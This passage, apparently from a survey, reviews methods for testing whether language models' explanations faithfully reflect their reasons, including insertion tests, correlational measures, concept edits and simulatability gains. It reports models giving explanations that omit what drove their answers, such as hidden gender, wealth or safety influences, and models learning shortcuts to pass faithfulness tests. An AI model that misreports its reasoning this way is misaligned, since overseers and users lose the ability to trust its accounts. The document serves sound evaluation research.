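Kumar and Talukdar designed NILE to make it easier to test whether a system uses its explanations. It has three text generators, each trained only on human explanations for one label. Given a new sentence pair, one generator writes an explanation for entailment, one for contradiction and one for neutral. Another network scores these candidates, and the system outputs the highest-scoring label with its explanation. Because each generator always explains the same label, the presence of an entailment explanation no longer indicates which label the system will choose.

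When the scoring network received only the explanations, its accuracy on the SNLI test set was between 84.13% and 88.11%, depending on how it combined them. The researchers' reproduction of explain-then-predict reached 86.22%. When the scoring network also received the sentence pair, NILE's accuracy rose to about 91%, close to the 91.49% of the classifier that used no explanations.

But with access to the pair, the scoring network could score well without evaluating the explanations. One version read the pair and all three explanations together. Its accuracy on the development set fell only from 91.7% to 91.2% when the researchers deleted the explanations.

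Other versions scored each explanation separately, together with the pair. Without explanations, these versions could not distinguish the labels, and their accuracy fell to 33.8%, roughly chance. Kumar and Talukdar noted that this drop could occur even if the network disregarded the argument in each explanation. It could recognize an entailment explanation from its wording, then decide from the pair alone whether the pair is an entailment.

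They tested this by replacing each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different pair. Accuracy fell only from about 91.6% to between 88.1% and 89.6%, so the networks had mostly been using the wording as a cue. The researchers then trained new versions with extra examples that required the network to prefer the right explanation to random ones for the same label. In these versions, the same replacement reduced accuracy from about 91% to 35.3% or less.

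The retrained networks clearly depend on an explanation that fits the pair, but they may not use its argument. A network could reject most shuffled explanations just because they mention the wrong people and objects. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that their remedy leaves room for other biases. Even if the network compares the arguments, the chosen explanation only supports its own label and doesn't show a user why the network chose it over the other two.

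### Writing both as one text

input → label → explanation, within a single output

In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used a single model instead of separate components. The model was T5, a Google language model that performs every task by turning one text into another. For example, it classifies a film review by writing the word "negative" instead of assigning a score to a category. The researchers put "explain" before some training inputs and added an explanation to the target output, as in "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without "explain", the target was only the label, so the same model could learn from examples with and without explanations.

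The larger of their two models, with 11 billion parameters, labeled 92.3% of e-SNLI pairs correctly. For each of 100 explanations, five online workers judged whether it supported the predicted label. The majority accepted 90% of the model's explanations, compared with 78% of the human explanations in the dataset. On CoS-E, they accepted 30% of the model's explanations and 16% of the human ones, mainly because many of the human explanations are poor. These figures measure plausibility, and the researchers warn that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

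After training on all the CoS-E labels but only 100 explanations, the model wrote explanations that the researchers found similar in quality to those of a model trained on all the explanations. Its label accuracy was also about the same. This suggests that the model could already argue for an answer and learned mainly when to do so and in what format.

A single text makes it easy to change the order. If x is the input, y the label and e the explanation, the two possibilities are:

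- Label first: p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)
- Explanation first: p(e, y | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

When a model generates the label y first, the label's probability is p(y | x), which does not depend on the explanation e. When the explanation comes first, the probability is p(y | x, e), so the label can depend on the explanation but also directly on the input x. If p(y | x, e) is the same for every explanation, the explanation has no effect on the label. The two-network e-SNLI system used p(y | e) instead, so the input could affect the label only through the explanation, but the label could still depend on the explanation's wording alone.

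### Whether label and explanation depend on the same input

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared a single T5 model that writes the label and then the explanation with a pair of T5 models that explain first and then predict. The single model had half as many parameters and was more accurate, by 1.7 points on e-SNLI and by more than 10 points on both versions of CoS-E. However, it was 4 to 6 points less accurate on CoS-E than a model that wrote only labels. Writing the label first does not guarantee that the explanation is connected to it, so the researchers designed two tests for a connection.

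One test adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the same process produces the label and the explanation, both should become unstable at similar levels of noise. The researchers counted how many labels changed, and measured the quality of the explanations by how much they improved another model's accuracy. In CoS-E 1.0, both were stable up to a noise variance of about 15 and unstable from about 20. For the hamburger question, the model still answered "have fun" with a sensible explanation at 15. At 20, it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

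The other test checks whether the same words matter for both the label and the explanation. The researchers ranked the input words by their importance for the label, using gradients, which measure how strongly a small change to each word would affect an output. They hid the top 10, 20 or 30% of words, retrained the model and checked its explanations. They also did the reverse, hiding the words that mattered most for the explanation and checking the labels. In both cases, hiding the important words damaged the other output more than hiding random words did.

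The T5 models passed both tests on all three datasets. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the connection between prediction and explanation as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and it is quite a weak requirement. Enough noise will ruin any output that depends on the input, so it can ruin two outputs that have little else in common. Both outputs may also depend on the word "hamburger" but use it differently. The model might choose "have fun" because those words often appear near "friends" in its training data, and then write an argument about what people enjoy.

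### Reasoning, answer and explanation in current systems

question → reasoning → answer → explanation

Many current language models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. Developers may show this reasoning to the user, hide it or replace it with a summary. The answer then usually comes with an explanation for the user, or the user asks for one afterwards. In the e-SNLI experiments one explanation had to serve as both the model's reasoning and its account to the reader, but these are now separate texts. With r for the reasoning and the explanation last, their joint probability is:

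p(r, y, e | x) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) · p(e | x, r, y)

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can influence that answer, as in explain-then-predict. An explanation written after the answer has the same limits as in predict-then-explain. Even an accurate summary of the reasoning could be unfaithful, if the reasoning did not determine the answer. The explanation could also omit a consideration that appears in the reasoning and affected the answer, and a user who cannot see the reasoning would not notice.

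Some systems also delete the reasoning from the model's input before the user's next message. If the user then asks why the model gave its answer, the model has to explain it using only the rest of the conversation, much as the e-SNLI workers had to explain labels that other people had chosen.

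## Testing explanations by changing the input

Researchers can test an explanation by inserting a word into the model's input, as in the example of the joyous horses. If the answer changes, the inserted word is a reason for the new answer, so a faithful explanation should mention it. This test is useful because nobody has a list of the true reasons for a language model's answer against which to check an explanation.

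*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) bases its counterfactual test on this idea. In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicted "neutral", with the explanation that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model predicted "contradiction", which is sensible because the suit is black. But the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue".

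The researchers used two methods to find words to insert. In the first, they put a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. In the second, they trained another model, called an editor, to fill gaps in an input so that the result suited a given label. They then used the editor to generate words that suited a label the model being tested had not chosen. With each method, they tried four positions per example and four candidates at each position.

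The researchers tested four systems built from a small version of T5 on e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE. In ComVE, the model must pick which of two sentences violates common sense. The table gives the range across the four systems when they combined the two ways of finding words.

| Dataset | Examples where an insertion changed the answer | Share of these with an unfaithful explanation | Share of all examples |
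|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

Atanasova and colleagues emphasise that the last column does not estimate how often the explanations are unfaithful in general. An example counted as unfaithful if any of its insertions changed the answer without appearing in the new explanation, so trying more insertions could raise the figure. An example passed if no insertion changed the answer, even though that result gave no evidence about whether its explanation was faithful.

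One of the four systems wrote its explanation first and then chose a label from the explanation and the input together. This order did not make the system more faithful than the others. No system was consistently the most faithful, and this one had the highest rate of unfaithful explanations on CoS-E.

The researchers acknowledge that an inserted word might change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the input. They suspect this is rare but did not test it. They think the explanation should still mention the word, because inserting it changed the answer.

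### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

The second test gives the model only the reasons stated in its explanation. If those reasons were enough for the model to reach its original answer, it should give the same answer.

Most e-SNLI explanations follow fixed templates, which the researchers used to turn explanations into new inputs. In one example, the premise described people talking outside a building, and the hypothesis was that they were having a chat before going into work. The model answered "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers turned the two halves of this sentence into a new premise, "People are talking", and a new hypothesis, "They are having a chat". The model answered "entailment", which contradicts its earlier explanation.

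In ComVE, a model picks which of two sentences is nonsensical. The test replaces the sensible sentence with the explanation of why the other is nonsensical. Suppose the nonsensical sentence is that someone put an elephant in the fridge, and the explanation is that elephants are bigger than fridges. A model that relied on this reason should still pick the sentence about putting an elephant in the fridge as the nonsensical one.

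The researchers could rebuild 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI examples. They found unfaithful explanations in 7.7% to 9.7% of the whole test set, or about a fifth of the examples they rebuilt. (The paper's text gives a maximum of 14%, but its table does not.) On ComVE, where they could rebuild every example, they found unfaithful explanations in 22.7% to 40.3%. They could not find a way to apply the test to CoS-E.

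The results of this test depend heavily on how the researchers rebuild the input. People leave out details that the listener already knows, and good explanations omit them too. If the rebuilt input lacks such a detail, the model might change its answer even if the explanation correctly named the deciding factor.

### Counting the words that made no difference

In 2024, Siegel and colleagues pointed out a more basic flaw in the counterfactual test. A model can pass it by repeating the whole input as its explanation. That explanation always mentions the inserted word, but it doesn't help a reader tell which words mattered. To find out whether explanations are informative, researchers also have to look at the insertions that did not change the answer.

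Suppose a researcher makes 200 insertions and gets these results:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 30 | 10 |
| Answer stayed the same | 40 | 120 |

The simple test uses only the first row. The explanation omits the word in 10 of 40 cases, so the test reports 25% unfaithful. The correlation between changing the answer and appearing in the explanation uses all four numbers:

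φ = (30 × 120 − 10 × 40) / √(40 × 160 × 70 × 130) ≈ 0.42

The numbers under the square root are the totals of the two rows and the two columns. The correlation is 1 if the explanations mention exactly the words that changed the answer, and 0 if they mention those words at the same rate as the others. Here the model mentions 75% of the influential words and 25% of the others, so its explanations are somewhat informative.

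If another model mentions every insertion, the first row becomes 40 and 0, and the second becomes 160 and 0. The model scores 0% unfaithful on the simple test, which is a perfect score. The correlation is undefined, because the mentions never vary and the formula gives zero divided by zero, but researchers treat it as zero. If the model instead fails to mention one inserted word in ten at random, the rows become 36 and 4, and 144 and 16. It then scores 10% unfaithful on the simple test, still better than the first model's 25%, but the correlation is exactly zero.

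Siegel and colleagues also wanted to count how far an insertion shifted the model's answer. The simple test treats a word as influential if it moves a label's probability from 49% to 51% and so makes it the top choice, but not if it moves the probability from 1% to 49%. They therefore measured influence by the total variation distance between the probabilities before (P) and after (Q) the insertion:

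TVD = ½ Σ |P(label) − Q(label)|

For "joyous", this was 0.7. Their Correlational Counterfactual Test, or CCT, is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the word.

The two tests can lead to opposite conclusions. The table shows results for Llama 2 70B when it answered before explaining. ECQA's explanations are longer than CoS-E's.

| Dataset | Unfaithful on the simple test | CCT |
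|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA has the best result on the simple test and the worst on the CCT. The model's explanations for ECQA tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they usually included the inserted word whether or not it affected the model's prediction.

The CCT needs the probability of each label, which companies don't always reveal. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed the phi-CCT, which records only whether the answer changed. This is the correlation in the worked example. Across their experiments, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the CCT, while the simple test accounted for 9%. They also proved that if mentions are statistically independent of influence, the expected value of either correlation approaches zero as the dataset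 grows. By contrast, a model that answers at random and copies out its input gets a perfect score on the simple test.

### Length and model size

The correlation has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on how many insertions change the answer. If t is the share of influential words that the explanations mention, f the share of other words they mention, and k the number of influential insertions divided by the number of others, then:

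φ = √k (t − f) / √[(kt + f)(k(1 − t) + 1 − f)]

In the worked example, t is 0.75, f is 0.25 and k is 0.25. If only 4 of the 200 insertions had changed the answer, and the model had still mentioned the same share of the influential words and the same share of the others, the correlation would have fallen from 0.42 to 0.16. The explanations would separate influential words from others equally well, but nearly all the words they mentioned would be irrelevant. Rates this low do occur. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B.

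When influential words are this rare, the correlation falls more when a model mentions an irrelevant word than when it omits an influential one, which favours short explanations. Siegel and colleagues asked models for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and the same Qwen model appeared more faithful when its explanations were brief. So a developer could raise a model's score by asking it to write less.

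To remove this effect, the researchers plotted t against f for each length instruction and measured the area under the curve, which they call F-AUROC. It ranges from 0.5, for explanations that carry no information about influence, to 1. With a single length instruction, the model in the worked example would score 0.75 no matter how many insertions changed its answer.

The tests covered 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions for each dataset. Within each family, larger models gave more faithful explanations, and all the measures rose with accuracy on the task. The benefit of training models to follow instructions was less clear. Models without this training copied the length of the human explanations in their prompts, which was probably a major reason they scored better on some datasets and worse on others.

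Siegel and colleagues suggest that larger models' explanations may be more faithful by coincidence rather than because the models are better at reporting their reasons. On common-sense tasks, an accurate model may answer for much the same reasons as a person. If it has also learned to write what a person would find plausible, its explanations will match its reasons even if it isn't reporting them. They would stop matching when a model decides for a reason that people would reject, which is the case that matters most for oversight. The trend with size is therefore weak evidence that a large model's explanations would reveal such a reason. The models tested also predate the much more capable ones of 2026.

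### Faithfulness or self-consistency

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that all of these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with each other. A model's answer and explanation could agree even if the model produced them in different ways. Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

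CC-SHAP is a proposed measure that requires no changes to the wording of the input. It uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each input token contributes to an output. To estimate a token's contribution, the method hides different subsets of the other tokens and averages how much the output changes when that token is visible rather than hidden. CC-SHAP computes these contributions once for the answer and once for each token of the explanation. It rescales each set of contributions so that their absolute values add up to 1, averages the sets for the explanation, and compares this average with the set for the answer by cosine similarity.

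For example, suppose three words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer. If they contribute the same amounts to the explanation, CC-SHAP is 1. If they instead contribute 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, CC-SHAP is about 0.46. CC-SHAP can also be negative when words that favour the answer work against the explanation.

Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP and several earlier tests to 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. Some of the tests were for explanations written after the answer and others for reasoning written before it. The results differed widely. On e-SNLI, for example, between 1% and 65% of one Llama 2 model's outputs counted as faithful, depending on the test. CC-SHAP agreed most often with the counterfactual test. Its values for explanations written after the answer were low, between −0.19 and 0.25 on the three tasks in the main results.

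Unlike Siegel and colleagues, they found no trend with model size, but they say they could not rule one out. They compared only a few sizes, and 100 examples per task may be too few to detect a trend.

Siegel and colleagues replied to the main objection in 2024. They argued that if changing an input changes the model's output, the model's reasoning process depends on that input, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects this. They added that looking inside a model doesn't guarantee an accurate account of its reasoning either. One method searched a model's internal values for signs of what it "knows" to be true, but later work found that the method often picked up unrelated features.

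This reply is convincing when a model fails the test. If "blue" changes the answer and the explanation leaves it out, the explanation has omitted something that mattered, whatever happened inside the model. The reply is less convincing when a model passes, because a model can mention the right word and still misdescribe how it used the word. Parcalabescu and Frank describe CC-SHAP as another measure of self-consistency and don't claim that it solves this problem. Its requirement may also be too strict, because an explanation has to name the people and objects it is about, and those words may contribute more to the explanation than to the answer even when the explanation is accurate.

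### Unnatural and trivial changes

Random insertions often produce strange sentences, such as one about a "takeout person" standing in front of a brick wall. A model's behaviour on such inputs may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary ones. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues had a language model judge the edited sentences and kept the most sensible 20%. In 2025, they found that many of these were still highly unnatural and kept only the top 5%. For ComVE, an insertion can even break the task by making both sentences nonsensical or both sensible. The researchers reply that people still need to understand a model's reasons when its input is confusing, perhaps especially then.

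*From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), goes further and argues that the existing tests are unsuitable for language models. Its authors raise three problems that affect insertion tests:

- A model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice.
- Trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can change its answer.
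- Artificial edits may provoke unusual behaviour, such as a refusal, or contain hidden patterns that let a model do well on a test without revealing its reasoning.

Researchers can deal with the first problem by always taking the most probable token, as Siegel and colleagues did, or by collecting many responses to each input. The second problem is harder to deal with. In one of Siegel and colleagues' examples, the premise describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the older man is outdoors. Qwen 2.5 72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%, with the explanation that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. They count this explanation as unfaithful because it doesn't mention "greyish".

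But the colour of a building is hardly a reason to think that a man is outdoors, and another word in the same place might have had the same effect. If so, an explanation that cited the colour would also mislead the reader. The accurate explanation would be that the model's answer was unstable, but it would earn no credit on any of these tests. Researchers could check whether "greyish" in particular mattered by inserting several unrelated words at the same point. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly recommend treating sensitivity to the prompt as a separate source of variation.

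Insertion tests also miss some influences. If an input already contains a sufficient reason for the answer, adding a second one changes little, even if the model would have relied on it without the first. The tests check only whether the explanation contains the inserted word, so they miss synonyms and count an explanation that calls the word irrelevant as a mention. A model could also pass by mentioning only adjectives and adverbs, because the random method inserts only those.

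### Changing concepts instead of words

Users usually care more about whether an applicant's gender affected a decision than about whether a stray adjective did. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with some good qualities, was better qualified as a nurse. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

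To test this more generally, the researchers had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They defined the causal effect of a concept C on a question x as the average shift in the model's answers:

CE(x, C) = average over other values c′ of D_KL(P(answer | x with c′) ‖ P(answer | x))

Here D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They also measured how often the explanations implied that the concept had influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two quantities across the concepts in a question. They collected 50 responses to each question and combined information from similar concepts in different questions to make the estimates more stable. Unlike the insertion tests, their measure includes explanations given for the original question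 as well as for the edited ones.

They used 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table gives the average faithfulness, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

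GPT-3.5 was the weakest of the three models but scored highest on both tasks, which doesn't fit the trend that larger models are more faithful. However, the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily be wrong.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, one checking the oven and the other asking for help with measurements, and asked who was generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this was undetermined. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o explained that the situation was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both often chose the man who had asked for help, although the situation was no less ambiguous. The information about wealth had therefore influenced their answers, but their explanations did not mention this. The researchers think that safety training had taught the models to avoid such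 judgements when a question mentions social identity.

When the researchers swapped the men's wealth instead, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich. Its explanations never mentioned wealth. The researchers found that hidden social bias was more common in GPT-3.5 and hidden safety behaviour in GPT-4o. They point out that a single score doesn't distinguish between these kinds of unfaithfulness, so the model with the best score may be unfaithful in the more harmful way.

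In one medical question, a young woman had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing fluids and food. Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state on arrival, although it had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects. A doctor who checked only the evidence in the explanation would have missed her mental state.

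Changing a whole concept produces more natural questions than inserting a random word, but it relies on a model to make the changes, and GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated, and thirty questions per task is a small sample. Still, Siegel and colleagues describe work using similar methods on hiring, loans and university admissions, in which several biases affected the decisions of eight language models without being mentioned. These included familiar biases, such as race and gender, and less expected ones, such as how formally an applicant wrote.

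### Training models to pass the test

If a test can identify unfaithful explanations, developers can also use it to train a model to write more faithful ones. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* with two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They inserted either a random word or a hint about the answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into the input. Half of the insertions in their data changed the model's answer, so a model could not do well by always mentioning the insertion or never mentioning it.

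They compared two kinds of training. In supervised training, the model learned to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed its answer. In reinforcement learning, it wrote explanations and received a reward of 1 when it mentioned an influential insertion or left out one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise. It wrote 16 explanations for each prompt, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

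Supervised training taught the models to detect what influenced their answers. For random words, the correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from −0.013 to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. But when asked to explain an answer, the models still failed to mention the influences they could detect. They often wrote generic explanations or denied that the word had any effect.

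The explanations improved after reinforcement learning. The phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen on random words, and to 0.664 and 0.607 on hints. It reached 0.691 on StrategyQA, a question set that the researchers had kept out of training. If the data were balanced and both kinds of error were equally common, a score of 0.664 would mean that the explanations were right to mention or omit an insertion in about 83% of cases. The paper prints the same values of 0.664, 0.607 and 0.691 for supervised training. An exact match across two different tasks is unlikely, so one set of figures may be a mistake.

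The training transferred better to new datasets than to new kinds of insertion. Llama models trained on random words improved on hints, scoring 0.178, but those trained on hints did not improve similarly on random words. For Qwen, training did not transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues take the one positive result as suggestive evidence that Llama learned something general about mentioning influences.

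A model might score well on hints without having access to what influenced its answer. It could learn to mention the teacher whenever its answer matched the teacher's, which would often be right. That rule would also work on new datasets with the same kind of hint, but it would be useless for random words. The high scores for hints are therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the lower scores for random words.

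The researchers looked for two other shortcuts. The models did not copy more of the prompt to mention the insertion, but they did write shorter explanations, especially when they detected no influence. Shorter explanations reduce false mentions but may also leave out context that a reader needs. Before training began, the researchers recorded which insertions were influential, and they did not update these records during training. By the end, an insertion that once changed a model's answer may no longer have done so. The researchers did not measure how much the answers had changed, or whether the models became less accurate at the tasks.

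Other researchers have used different training signals. Because no genuinely faithful explanations are available to train on, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) constructs "pseudo-faithful" ones and fine-tunes models to imitate them. These are more likely to pass tests of faithfulness than the model's original explanations. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's general descriptions of its behaviour match what it does. For example, a model that says it refuses requests involving discrimination should refuse when it receives one. Training could achieve this match by changing either the description or the behaviour. Either change would make the description more accurate, but changing the behaviour would also change the model's decisions.

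*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar idea to a separate explainer for a reward model, which scores other models' responses. The explainer proposes a feature that might explain why one response scored higher than another. The researchers add this feature to the worse response and remove it from the better one, and the reward model scores both again. The evidence for the explanation is strongest when the worse response's score rises and the better one's falls. If the worse response's score rose only because any rewriting raises scores, the better one's would not fall.

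## Testing whether explanations help predict the model's behaviour

If an explanation accurately states why a model gave an answer, a reader should be able to use it to predict the model's answers to similar questions. Suppose a model predicts that an employee will soon leave a company and gives her recent arrival as the main reason. A reader would expect a different answer for an otherwise similar colleague who has been there for ten years. If the model gives the same answer, the explanation has misled the reader. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. Tests of simulatability can take account of everything in an explanation, whereas insertion tests check only whether it mentions a particular word.

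### Explanations that give away the answer

In the simplest test, an observer sees a question and the model's explanation, then guesses the model's answer. The observer may succeed just because the explanation contains the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from CoS-E, the collection of explained common-sense questions. The question was what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and the options were passing out, death and exhaustion. A model's explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." An observer can tell from this that the model chose exhaustion, but not why it chose that over passing out.

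The researchers used a version of T5 as the observer and trained it to predict a model's answer from the question, the explanation or both. They counted an explanation as leaking if the observer could predict the answer from the explanation alone. By this standard, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak. Hase and colleagues don't consider this a fault in itself, but they wanted to know what else the explanation contributes. Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability or LAS, is the average of two gains:

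LAS = ½ (gain from leaking explanations + gain from other explanations)

Each gain is the observer's accuracy with the question and explanation, minus its accuracy with the question alone. Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak, and these raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 100%. The other ten lower it from 60% to 50%. Overall accuracy rises 17 points, from 78% to 95%, but LAS is only (20 − 10) / 2 = 5 points because it weights the two groups equally.

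The table compares human explanations with those from four systems built on T5.

| Source of explanations | e-SNLI: accuracy | e-SNLI: LAS | CoS-E: accuracy | CoS-E: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| One explanation for each possible answer | 99.8% | 6.7 | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| Predict-then-explain | 99.97% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Explain-then-predict, with the question | 93.9% | 0.6 | 82.2% | 3.8 |
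| One model, explanation written without the label | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |

Predict-then-explain gave the observer the highest accuracy on CoS-E, but its LAS was slightly negative. LAS can be imprecise when nearly all explanations leak, because half the score then depends on the few that don't. On e-SNLI, for example, predict-then-explain had an LAS of 4.3, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 4.1.

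Three of the researchers also took the observer's role for 600 examples. Their judgements correlated fairly well with T5's on leakage (0.53), but less well on whether an explanation helped (0.29). Online workers' ratings of the explanations did not follow LAS and depended most on whether the explanation gave away the answer. This is another reason not to treat ratings as evidence of faithfulness.

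Even after the adjustment, the observer is still predicting the model's answer to the question that the explanation addresses. A good argument for that answer will help whether or not the model used it. To find out whether an explanation states the model's criteria, researchers have to ask the model a different question.

### Predicting answers to new questions

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether observers could use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to related questions. They call this property counterfactual simulatability. For example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't.

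The researchers had language models write questions related to each explanation. Online workers judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and the researchers discarded questions where it did not. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the implied answer. On yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Precision did not clearly differ between explanations given before the answer and those given after it. As a check, the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

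Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012). Different workers' plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so noise in the ratings cannot fully explain this result. Therefore, training a model to write explanations that people like may not make its behaviour easier to predict.

However, a precision of 80% is hard to interpret because an observer who knew the model's original answer might have predicted many of the new ones without reading the explanation. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many.

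Some mismatches may also have nothing to do with the explanation. If a model's explanation states that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader would expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can, because pigs are omnivores. A model that lacks this fact about pigs could answer "no" without contradicting its explanation. Similarly, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea one. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader knows that the model compares weights, but also needs to know what weight it uses for a dollar bill. In such cases, the test mostly measures whether the reader and the model use the same facts about the world.

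### Measuring the gain from an explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, addressed these problems by adding a baseline without explanations and using new questions that stay close to the original. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets. The models had to predict whether:

- a patient has heart disease
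- a patient has diabetes
- a patient's breast cancer will return
- a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on the 1994 US census
- a bank customer took out a term deposit
- an employee will soon leave

In the seventh dataset, Moral Machines, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model chooses which group of people the car should kill.

For the first six tasks, the researchers paired each case with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age and education. Every case therefore had a combination of features that occurs in the data, whereas editing one feature at a time can create impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later. Some cases don't describe real people, because the employee dataset is synthetic and the researchers generated the car dilemmas from templates. They used 1,000 pairs from each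 dataset, 7,000 in total.

The model under test answered and explained the first case in each pair. Another model, the predictor, then saw both cases and the model's answer to the first, and predicted its answer to the second. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. Five models served as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results. Their measure is normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

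NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80%, NSG is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.33, so the explanations removed a third of the errors. NSG is 1 if the predictors make no errors with the explanations, and negative if the explanations make their predictions worse.

Explanations helped predict the behaviour of all 18 models, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The table shows the smallest and largest models tested from each open-weight family, and two models from each of the other families. The last column gives the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong when given the explanation.

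| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
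| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Model size had a mixed effect. Among the six Qwen models, NSG rose with every increase in size. Among the Gemma models, it rose sharply from 1 to 4 billion parameters, where it reached 36.5%, the highest of any model, and then levelled off. The proprietary models showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of capability. But Siegel and colleagues, using insertions, found that larger models did better within every family. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2 reason for longer made little difference. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users helped predictors more than the models' own reasoning text, which was over five times as long.

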